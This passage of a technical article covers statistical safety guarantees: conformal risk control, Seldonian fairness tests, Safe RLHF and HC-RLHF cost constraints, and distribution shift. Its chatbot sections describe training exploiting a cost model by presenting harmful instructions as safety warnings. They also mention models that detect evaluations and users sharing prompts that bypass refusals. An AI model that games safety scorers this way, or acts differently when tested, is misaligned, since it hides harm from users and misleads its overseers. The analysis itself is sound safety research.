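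$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le c,$$

where R̂ is the measured refusal rate and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 1,000 applicants, the threshold may refuse up to 99 of them.

The term B/(n + 1) assumes that the next creditworthy applicant will be refused. If the lender could see all 1,001 applicants, it would pick the highest threshold that refuses at most 10 per cent of them. The formula's threshold is never higher than this threshold. If the order of the applicants carries no information, the next applicant is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance that the formula's threshold refuses them is at most 10 per cent.

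*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that this chance is an average over both the next applicant and the records used to choose the threshold. The lender's own threshold may refuse 11 per cent of creditworthy applicants for as long as it stays in use. For 95 per cent confidence in that threshold, the lender can use fixed-sequence testing with an exact count, which allows about 84 refusals in 1,000 instead of 99.

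In an experiment on medical images, results varied from one random split of the data to another. The model marked the pixels in each image that belonged to a growth in the gut, and the share of those pixels it missed was limited to 10 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for choosing the setting and 781 for checking it. The missed share averaged 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45 per cent of the splits exceeded the limit. Part of the spread is noise from checking each setting on only 781 images.

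The lender can't apply this method to its approval gap, because lowering the threshold can either widen or narrow the gap. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, where adding or removing one record hardly changes the resulting loss. For general losses and a finite grid of settings, the possible excess over the limit shrinks only at roughly 1/√n, so much of the saving in data disappears. For losses that fit the original method, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a general way to improve on it while keeping the same limit on the expected loss.

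### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict a student's grade average over the first three semesters of university, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two sexes differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The quasi-Seldonian versions had a limit of 0.05 on this difference. They always returned a model, and the difference was between 0.01 and 0.03, though their squared errors were slightly larger.

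The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. The training sets were therefore almost identical, so the results provide little evidence of how often the guarantee would hold on fresh data. To test that, a second experiment used 250 random training sets of each size. The classifiers had to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under each of five fairness constraints in turn. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the constraint in fewer than 5 per cent of trials in every case. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often broke it when they had little data, even when it used a fairness definition they were designed for. With little data, however, the Seldonian classifiers sometimes returned no model or a less accurate one.

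In the later rerun for *Tutorial E*, the developers used a newer version of Fairlearn, which reached nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data but still broke the 80 per cent rule with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian classifier needed the most data but never broke a constraint. With 50 trials at each sample size, finding no violations shows only that the failure rate is below about 5.8 per cent, so the results are consistent with the promised 5 per cent limit but do not quite confirm it.

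The diabetes experiment used reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes often calculate their insulin dose before a meal with a formula:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}.$$

CF and CR have to suit the individual. For a blood sugar of 158, a target of 108 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give 10 units of insulin, while CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 give about 12. In the simulated patient that Thomas and colleagues studied, the first setting was close to ideal, but the second often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

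The algorithm started from a range of settings that a physician might choose, with one setting drawn at random from the range for each simulated day. It then looked for a better range among 27 narrower ones. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the original range, with δ = 0.05. Because there were so few candidates, the algorithm tested all 27 on the same days, with a Bonferroni correction, instead of splitting the data. It used importance sampling to estimate how each narrower range would perform, giving more weight to days whose settings were more likely under that range.

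In 200 simulated trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar more prevalent. The same algorithm without the constraint often did when it had little data, even though its objective already penalised low blood sugar. The unconstrained version needed about 75 days of data before 95 per cent of its choices were safe. The quasi-Seldonian version began to return new ranges frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay here. These results cover only one simulated patient, for whom 200 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1.5 per cent.

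### What "No Solution Found" costs

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the Seldonian criterion, so the lender also needs to know how often a good classifier would pass the test. The table gives the chance of passing with 1,000 people per group and a 40 per cent approval rate in group A.

| Population gap | Measured gap at most 0.05 | Upper bound at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
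| 0 | 98% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 34% |
| 0.04 | 68% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 32% | 2% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 0.1% |

The safety test rejects nearly all the infeasible classifiers, but it also rejects 89 per cent of classifiers with a gap of 0.04 and more than half of those with no gap, so a test this small is a poor way to find a usable classifier.

The harm from a failed test depends on what stays in use. If the lender's current process has a gap of 0.12, rejecting a classifier with a gap of 0.04 leaves applicants in B worse off than accepting it would. In the diabetes experiment, "No Solution Found" meant that the patient kept the original range, which included settings that often caused low blood sugar, so the result was safe only in the sense that it was no worse than before.

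The answer also doesn't show what went wrong. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, the requirements may be impossible to meet together, or there may be too little data for the confidence the user asked for. More records would help only in the second case. The lender can use the measured gap and the margin to judge which is more likely, but after looking at them it needs new records, or a correction planned in advance, for its next test.

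The lender could also accept a higher risk. With δ = 0.2, a classifier with a gap of 0.04 would pass 35 per cent of the time instead of 11. The lender must choose δ before it sees the result, because if it raises δ after a failed test, δ no longer limits the chance of using an infeasible classifier.

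## What do the tests establish for a language model trained under a safety constraint?

The lender struggled to pass a safety test because it had too few records. A chatbot's developer can easily test thousands of prompts, because it can generate a response to each one and score it with a cost model almost immediately. But a response with a low cost score may still be harmful.

### Separate scores for help and harm

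Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example answers, which produces a reference model. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase its reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. This single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, as when refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful.

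Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two aims. Their annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R, and the harm labels and rankings trained a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

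$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and τ is the limit (written c elsewhere). Training is primal-dual and updates the Lagrange multiplier using a moving average of recent costs.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3 on the average cost. Each round used new responses, new human labels and new reward and cost models. On evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and they also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Training with a fixed weight on the cost gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness at all seven weights tried, from 0.01 to 100. This was early evidence that a constraint could work for a language model, but Dai and colleagues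 did not test whether the average cost was within the limit on held-out prompts.

### A margin in training and a test afterwards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduced HC-RLHF, which adds such a test. It also trains the model to a stricter limit, to make passing more likely. If m̂ and ŝ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of recent responses, the training constraint is

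$$\hat m+K(\delta)\,\hat s\le\tau,\qquad K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

B is the number of responses in each training step, n_s is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t is the Student's t multiplier. The first term of K(δ) allows for noise in a small batch, and the second is twice the margin that the safety test will require. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

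Suppose B = 128, n_s = 4,000, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. Then K(δ) is about 0.50, so the model must reach an average cost of about −5 in training. The safety test requires a measured average of only −0.2. The training margin is about 25 times the test margin, almost entirely because of the batch term.

For the test, the candidate model answers each held-out prompt, and the developer subtracts the limit from each cost:

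$$z_i=C(x_i,y_i)-\tau.$$

HC-RLHF then applies the Student's t version of the safety test to the zᵢ, with a limit of 0. The algorithm printed in the paper does not subtract τ, although the paper's definition of the constraint does. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but when τ = −12 the printed version could pass a model with an average cost of −1.

By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose population average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The proof is the one used for safety tests in general, and it assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed. With 4,000 independent prompts, that is a reasonable approximation unless a few extreme costs dominate the average. If one response in 10,000 had a cost 50 higher than the rest, a test sample with no such responses would underestimate the average by only 0.005.

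Hoeffding's inequality does not require this assumption. For costs known to lie between −30 and 30, it would give a margin of about 1.0 instead of 0.2. Both margins are small compared with the changes in cost that training produces, so sampling error is a minor problem here.

### How much the experiments show

The main check of the guarantee used Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. The researchers trained it 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples and tested each resulting model on a large held-out dataset. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9.5 per cent, just below the promised maximum of 10 per cent.

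However, every candidate passed the safety test, so HC-RLHF would have had the same results without it. The large training margin may well explain why they all passed, and the experiment gives no evidence of whether the test would reject an infeasible model.

The researchers could run a more informative experiment at little expense by training one model to an average cost slightly above the limit and testing it repeatedly on fresh sets of 4,000 prompts. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a model exactly at the limit should pass about 10 per cent of the time, and one 0.1 above it should pass about 3 per cent of the time. A model 0.5 below the limit should pass 97 per cent of the time.

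A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA3.2-3B, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Each method was run once at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed the last two, while HC-RLHF met all five. We would expect this result if a margin helps, but the evidence is thin. If two failures fell at random among ten runs, both would be in Safe RLHF's five runs 22 per cent of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the safety test, because a developer could apply the same test to a model trained with Safe RLHF.

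These results all rely on the cost model. As a partly independent check, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare responses to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the LLaMA model trained with HC-RLHF as less harmful than the one trained with Safe RLHF in 46 comparisons and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a difference at least this large would arise about 6 per cent of the time. Even a clear difference would not show that either model's rate of harm was acceptable, because the comparisons measure only relative harm.

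### What a cost of zero means

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. For two responses to the same prompt, the model's predicted probability that people will judge y₁ more harmful than y₂ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)]}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two costs, so a developer could add any number b(x) to every cost for prompt x without changing them. The comparisons therefore determine the costs only up to a constant for each prompt.

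Suppose a chatbot has an average cost of 3 and the limit is 0. Subtracting 5 from every cost leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged but lowers the average to −2, so the chatbot meets the limit even though its responses are the same. The amount subtracted can also vary between prompts, so detailed instructions for making a weapon could have a cost of −1 and a harmless recipe a cost of 2.

In practice, the cost model's starting parameters and training method determine the constants, but they don't necessarily place zero at the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. For example, a common penalty on large scores tends to put zero near the average response in the comparison data. If half of those responses are harmful, an average cost of zero is a poor safety standard.

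Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that their reference model had an average cost of about 0 before any training under a safety constraint, but only 55 per cent of its responses were safe according to the cost model. For comparison, they trained a Safe RLHF model with a limit of −10, and 93 per cent of its responses counted as safe.

Dai and colleagues had anchored the zero with their safety labels. Let s = 1 for a response labelled harmful and s = −1 for one labelled harmless. Their training loss for the cost model includes an extra term for each response,

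$$\log\big(1+e^{-s\,C(x,y)}\big).$$

A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss. If the developer subtracted 5 from every cost, the same response would have a cost of −3 and add 3.05. The loss is lower when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so the constants are no longer arbitrary.

On test data, the sign of the cost matched the human label for 95.6 per cent of responses in the first round, but for only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two. From the second round on, researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful responses, which may have made classification harder. Some of the mismatch also comes from the annotators, who agreed with one another on safety about 67 per cent of the time.

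The HC-RLHF paper drops the label terms, which it describes as artificially widening the difference between harmful and harmless responses. Its theorem still holds because it concerns the average cost, whatever that cost represents. But without those terms, a limit of 0 has no clear meaning in terms of harm, and neither does the finding that the cost model classed at least 97 per cent of HC-RLHF's responses as safe.

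A developer without safety labels could instead limit the difference between two models' average costs on the same prompts. The constant b(x) appears in both averages and cancels, so requiring the new model's average to be at least 10 below the reference model's would mean the same thing whatever the constants were. The developer still could not tell from this difference whether either model was safe enough.

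Another option is to check what the scores correspond to before choosing the limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sorted responses by their scores from a harmlessness model, where higher is better, and asked GPT-4 to label them. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The useful threshold was therefore well below zero, but it applied to one model's responses, and training against the score can change what −12 means.

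### Training against an imperfect score

A cost model can be accurate on the responses that people labelled but inaccurate on the responses that the trained model produces. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high reward and low predicted cost, and some responses have a low predicted cost only because the cost model underestimates it.

In the made-up example below, a chatbot can respond to dangerous requests in three ways. Actual harm is on the same scale as the cost.

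| Response | Reward | Cost | Actual harm | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −5 | −5 | 60% | 5% |
| Plain instructions | 9 | 8 | 8 | 39% | 0% |
| Instructions presented as a safety warning | 9 | −4 | 7 | 1% | 95% |

Before training, the average cost is 0.08 and the average harm is 0.19, so the cost model looks accurate. After training, the average cost is −4.05 and the average harm is 6.40. The cost model misjudges a type of response that was rare before training, and training made that type the usual one.

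The safety test can't detect this, because it uses the same cost model. The chatbot would easily pass with a limit of 0, and testing it on more prompts would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal errors that the cost model also makes on those prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges the equivalent problem for the reward model, overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses falls. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits the damage, because it is large for a jump from 1 to 95 per cent, but it does not remove the incentive. A stricter limit on the cost could make matters worse, since the model has to find responses with lower scores, and not all of them will be less harmful.

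### Human labels on the final model's responses

To fix this directly, the developer can draw new prompts from the population, generate one response to each from the final model with the settings planned for release, and ask people to label the responses. Labels collected before training are not enough, because in the example they would cover hardly any of the responses that later became common.

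The developer can use these labels to test the harmful-response rate itself. With 1,000 labelled responses, the developer could certify a rate below 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence if people judged at most 20 harmful. The labels also show whether the cost model has become less accurate. If the cost model classed 1 per cent of the responses as harmful and people classed 15 per cent as harmful, the developer would know that training had exploited the cost model's errors.

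Dai and colleagues came close to this. They collected new labels in each round, and their figure of 2.45 per cent comes from people labelling the final model's responses. This is better evidence about harm than an average cost, but they reported it without a confidence bound or a limit set in advance. Their evaluation prompts were also chosen to cover the 14 categories of harm, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

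Human labelling is slower and more expensive than running a cost model, and people disagree about what is harmful. A developer can limit the labelling by using the cost model throughout training and saving human labels for the final test. If the language model fails that test and the developer retrains it, the next test needs new labels on the retrained model's responses.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 try to improve the training step. Guarantees for primal-dual training often cover an average over the run, but developers usually release the last model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use "optimistic" updates, which dampen swings by responding to the trend in the violation as well as its size. Each update changes the multiplier according to 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the current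 excess over the limit. If the excess falls from 3 to 1, an ordinary update still raises the multiplier, but an optimistic one uses 2 − 3 = −1 and starts to lower it.

Li and colleagues prove that the last model approaches the best feasible one if training can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. For a model with a fixed set of parameters, they prove only that it ends up near the best one, so it may still slightly exceed the limit. In an experiment with Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models, the optimistic version of primal-dual training met the constraint, and the ordinary version did worse on safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that would destabilise ordinary training. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF experiments, so the result is little evidence of how Safe RLHF behaves with well-chosen settings.

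A stricter goal is to keep the model feasible at every step of training, which matters if people see its responses before training ends. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a multiple of the logarithm of the remaining room under the limit to the training objective. The logarithm falls without bound as the room shrinks to zero, which pushes the model back from the limit. They estimate the room from judgments of whether individual responses are acceptable rather than from comparisons between responses, so the position of the limit does not depend on an arbitrary constant.

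They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, training only eight parameters that they added to it. By their estimates, 43.5 per cent of the models produced during ordinary primal-dual training exceeded the limit, and none did with the new method. The new method's final helpfulness score was lower, at 2.74 compared with 2.94. They simulated the judges using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Each of the 300 rounds used 256 judgements of acceptability on each of 1,024 responses. That is nearly 80 million judgements in all, which would be impractical to collect from people.

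Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a comparison between the new model's whole distribution of costs and the reference model's. Their constraint adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires the total to reach a chosen amount (10 in their experiments). As written, it does not subtract any deterioration. A model could meet the constraint by lowering its costs by 12 in the best 90 per cent of cases, for a total of 10.8, even if it raised them by 50 in the worst 10 per cent. They acknowledge that the promised reduction in risk depends on such deterioration vanishing, and say that in practice it typically approaches zero as training continues.

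A further test compared the models on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Five of the method's seven versions won more comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost, although the differences were often small compared with the variation between training runs. All seven clearly beat the reference model, as did Safe RLHF. This is some evidence that lowering a learned cost also reduces harm as judged by a different model.

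Even with better training theory, an average constraint still limits only the average. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a guarantee for a finite amount of data, but states that the guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or responses, or when the distribution of prompts changes. Other methods leave the trained model unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is generating its response, so the safety test has to include that adjustment.

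It is unclear how widely large developers train under explicit constraints. Published accounts differ even about Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. Dai and colleagues group it with methods that require hand-set weights between reward and cost, while the HC-RLHF paper lists it among methods that use a safety model as a constraint. The evidence for Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A much larger model might be better at finding responses that a cost model misjudges.

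## Why can a model that passed its test break the constraint in use?

A safety test on held-out data covers only the model that the lender tested and the population that supplied the test records. The proof does not apply if either changes, so the approval gap can exceed 0.05 a year later even if the test was correct and sampling error was negligible.

### When the applicants change

Suppose the classifier approves 40 per cent of applicants in group A. In group B it approves 50 per cent of salaried applicants and 20 per cent of the self-employed. When 60 per cent of B's applicants are salaried, B's approval rate is

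0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.38,

so the gap is 0.02. The lender then expands into a region where only 40 per cent of B's applicants are salaried. B's approval rate becomes

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32,

and the gap rises to 0.08, well over the limit, although the classifier still treats each kind of applicant exactly as before.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Here the inputs changed within one group. Other changes affect the lender's constraints differently.

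If the groups' shares of applicants change but each group's own applicants stay the same, the approval gap does not change, because it compares rates within groups. The change can still affect whether the model meets a limit on the overall approval rate. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write that rate as r_A + π(r_B − r_A), where r_A and r_B are the groups' approval rates and π is B's share of applicants. With approval rates of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, doubling B's share from 20 to 40 per cent would lower the overall rate from 0.36 to 0.32.

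The share of creditworthy people within a group can also change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where creditworthy applicants in each group still look like earlier creditworthy applicants, and likewise for the others. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, but a group's approval rate is

creditworthy share × true positive rate + (1 − creditworthy share) × false positive rate.

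The earlier classifier, which met both of the lender's fairness limits, approved 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group. It also approved 5 per cent of other applicants in A and about 22 per cent in B. If the creditworthy share of B falls from 40 to 30 per cent, B's approval rate drops from 0.45 to 0.39, and the gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 0.05 to 0.11. Equal opportunity still holds exactly because the classifier still approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group.

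Asiaee and Aryan prove that exact demographic parity can hold after such a change only if the classifier's decisions carry no information about creditworthiness, or if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In this example, the creditworthy share of group A would have to fall by about 7.8 points to offset the 10-point fall in group B.

Finally, the link between inputs and outcomes can change. Suppose economic conditions leave 10 of the 64 approved creditworthy applicants in B unable to repay, while 10 refused applicants in B who couldn't have repaid become able to. The applications look the same, so the approval gap doesn't change. But the classifier now approves only 54 of B's 80 creditworthy applicants, and the equal opportunity gap rises from zero to 0.125.

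| What changes | Approval gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of applicant within a group | Can change | Can change |
| Each group's share of all applicants | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The creditworthy share of a group, with applications otherwise as before | Can change | Stays the same |
| Which applicants can repay, with the same applications | Stays the same | Can change |

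Real populations usually change in several of these ways at once.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If it gives harmful responses to 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 20 per cent of prompts written to provoke them, its overall rate is 0.3 per cent when provocative prompts make up 1 per cent of the total, and 2.1 per cent when they make up 10 per cent. A chatbot certified on the first mix as meeting a limit of 1 per cent would break that limit on the second.

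### Evidence from other places and later years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a set of prediction tasks from US census surveys, with separate data for each state and each year from 2014 to 2018. For one task, they trained a classifier on one state's data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, adjusted its decisions to achieve demographic parity between racial groups there, and tested it on the other 49 states. Both the parity gap and the accuracy varied widely, and a classifier that met the constraint in its training state could violate it in another.

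Time mattered much less. A classifier trained on national data from 2014 and adjusted for parity still satisfied it in each year up to 2018, though its accuracy fell slightly. This was a mild test, because those years included no recession. National figures can also hide state-level changes that cancel out. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) applies classifiers trained on individual states' 2014 data to the 2018 data, and shows that the demographic parity violation can grow while accuracy falls.

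Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on data from California and tested them on 11 other states. Two existing fairness methods predicted high incomes less often in states with a larger share of White residents, falling below the researchers' target rate. The researchers' own method stayed closest to the target but still varied somewhat, which they attribute to differences between states other than racial make-up. A constant rate isn't always desirable, however, because an accurate classifier should predict fewer high incomes in a state where fewer people earn them.

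Checking each input separately may not reveal a harmful change in the data. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, took a classifier with a parity gap of at most 0.02 on the COMPAS data and reweighted the records. The gap rose to at least 0.2, although the distribution of each feature looked almost the same.

Suppose A makes up 80 per cent of the lender's applicants, and the classifier's approval rate for each employment type is the same in both groups. If B's self-employed share rises by 20 points and A's falls by 5, the overall self-employed share doesn't change. But A's approval rate rises to 0.415 and B's falls to 0.32, so the gap is 0.095. The lender has to look at employment within each group to notice the shift.

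### Changes to the system and its effects

Sometimes the lender breaks the constraint by changing the system after the test. Suppose it raises the score needed for approval because money is short. If more of B's approved applicants were just above the old threshold, A's approval rate might fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and B's from 0.38 to 0.22, widening the gap from 0.02 to 0.08. Replacing a tested mixture of models with one of its members is equally risky. New instructions or access to a new tool can change a chatbot's responses even if the model's parameters stay the same.

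Applicants may also adapt to the model. If people learn that the classifier approves salaried applicants more often, some of the self-employed may set up companies that pay them a salary. Suppose 15 per cent of applicants in group A do this and their chance of approval rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A's approval rate rises by 0.045, and if nobody in B does the same, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.065. Similarly, users of a chatbot may share prompts that get around its refusals.

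Decisions can also affect who applies next, which can make the measured gap misleading. Suppose 1,000 people from B apply, 600 salaried and 400 self-employed, and the classifier approves 380 of them. If half of the self-employed then stop applying, the next round has 600 salaried and 200 self-employed applicants, and the classifier approves 340. B's approval rate has risen from 0.38 to 0.425, above A's, and the gap is still within the limit. But 40 fewer people in B get loans, and the 200 who stopped applying no longer appear in the records.

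A developer can constrain the later effects of decisions directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the Seldonian criterion to these effects. For the lender, the constrained quantity might be applicants' savings two years after a decision. The developer needs records of what followed earlier decisions, and the link between decisions and later effects has to remain stable.

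A language model may also behave differently in a test than in use because it detects signs of the test. Some models generate statements during an evaluation that they may be being tested. Such statements do not show that the model behaves worse in use, but they make its test results weaker evidence of how it will behave there.

### Allowing for a shift before release

If the lender expects its applicants to change, it can require the constraint to hold for a range of populations. Mandal and colleagues do this by reweighting the training records. Their method is a two-player game like those described earlier, but the player who sets the multipliers first uses linear programs to find the weights that produce the largest gap. The game produces a random mixture of classifiers whose loss is also low under the least favourable weights.

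The theorem allows every possible weighting, including one that puts all of A's weight on a single approved applicant and all of B's on a single refused one, which makes the gap 1. A useful classifier can't keep the gap small under every weighting, because it would have to give everybody nearly the same chance of approval.

In their tests, Mandal and colleagues therefore allowed each record's weight to change by only a limited percentage and kept the groups' shares fixed. Even a 10 per cent allowance can widen the gap in approval rates from 0.02 to 0.098, because A's rate can rise from 0.40 to 0.44 while B's falls from 0.38 to 0.342. Covering the lender's change in applicant mix would require a 50 per cent allowance, because the self-employed share of B grows by half. That allowance also covers a far less plausible population in which the gap is 0.41.

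On most of the four datasets the researchers tried, the gap grew more slowly under reweighting than with existing methods. Accuracy on the original data fell by up to 5 to 10 per cent. The theorem offers little assurance about these classifiers because it requires a number of rounds proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of training records and ε is the target gap. For about 1,300 records and a target of 0.05, n/ε² is about 500,000, but the researchers used five or ten rounds in that part of the algorithm.

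A developer who knows what is likely to change can use a narrower guarantee. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for this purpose. The developer names an attribute, such as employment type, and gives a range for the share of people in each category. Shifty assumes that the distribution of people within each category stays the same, and returns a model only if its upper confidence bound is within the limit for every mix those ranges allow.

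Suppose the lender tests its classifier on 8,000 people from A and 2,000 from B, and finds the approval rates given above. At the current mix, with 40 per cent of B self-employed, the measured gap is 0.02 and the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.039, so the classifier passes. If the range goes up to 45 per cent, the worst-case gap is 0.035 with an upper bound of 0.054, and the classifier fails. It passes only up to a share of about 43 per cent. If the range reached 60 per cent, the gap itself would be 0.08, above the limit, so the lender would need a different classifier rather than more test records.

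Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments and found results that supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm the original claim that Shifty loses no accuracy given enough training data. The guarantee fails if the new population is outside the chosen range, or if self-employed applicants in the new region differ from those in the old one.

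Another approach covers every distribution within a chosen distance of the data, without specifying what might cause the change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the data points must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 records from a credit dataset, trained a classifier, and computed the largest unfairness within a distance of 0.01. In 10,000 repetitions, this worst-case value usually exceeded the true unfairness on the full dataset. However, the samples came from that dataset, so the experiment shows protection against sampling error rather than against a real change in population. The lender would also have trouble deciding what distance corresponds to opening branches in another region.

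### Limiting the change from one policy to the next

When a developer updates a policy, part of the coming shift is the change in how often the policy chooses each action, and the developer knows this part exactly. Conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, uses this knowledge. It needs an old policy whose risk is within the limit, records of that policy's actions and their losses, and the probability of each action under both policies.

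The method caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If π₀ is the old policy, π₁ the new one and β the cap, the policy in use chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

$$\min\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

A small β gives a policy close to the old one, and a large β gives the new one.

Suppose a delivery robot's old policy crosses a crowded hall on 10 per cent of deliveries and goes around it on the rest. Crossing causes a near-collision one time in five, so the near-collision rate is 2 per cent of deliveries. A new, faster policy would cross on 90 per cent of deliveries, raising the rate to 18 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the robot may cross on at most 25 per cent of deliveries, which corresponds to β = 1/3.

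The developer doesn't know the one-in-five figure but has records of 1,000 deliveries under the old policy, including 100 crossings with 20 near-collisions. To estimate the risk if the robot crossed on 25 per cent of deliveries, the developer gives each crossing a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 and each detour a weight of 0.75/0.90 ≈ 0.83. This gives a weighted near-collision rate of exactly 5 per cent. The method then adds one imaginary delivery with the largest possible weight and loss, which raises the estimate to 5.2 per cent. It increases β in steps from the safest value and stops before this adjusted estimate exceeds the limit, at a crossing rate of about 24 per cent.

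Choosing β from the records introduces a further error, which the theorem bounds. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, relative to its size, when one record is replaced. For α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss could be as high as 0.0595. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are impractical to compute when there have been many rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

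In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling protein design. Without the method, over 80 per cent of its proposals eventually broke the problem's feasibility rules. With it, the researchers could control that rate, and limits somewhat above 60 per cent led to slightly better solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a model chose which records to learn from, and the method kept violations to the chosen limit of 20 per cent on three datasets. These limits are much looser than a developer would accept for dangerous errors.

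The method handles changes the developer makes to the policy, but assumes that the situations come from a stable distribution. If the hall becomes more crowded and crossing causes a near-collision 40 per cent of the time, a crossing rate of 24 per cent gives a near-collision rate of nearly 10 per cent. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes in the situations and recalibrating when they occur.

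### Monitoring after release

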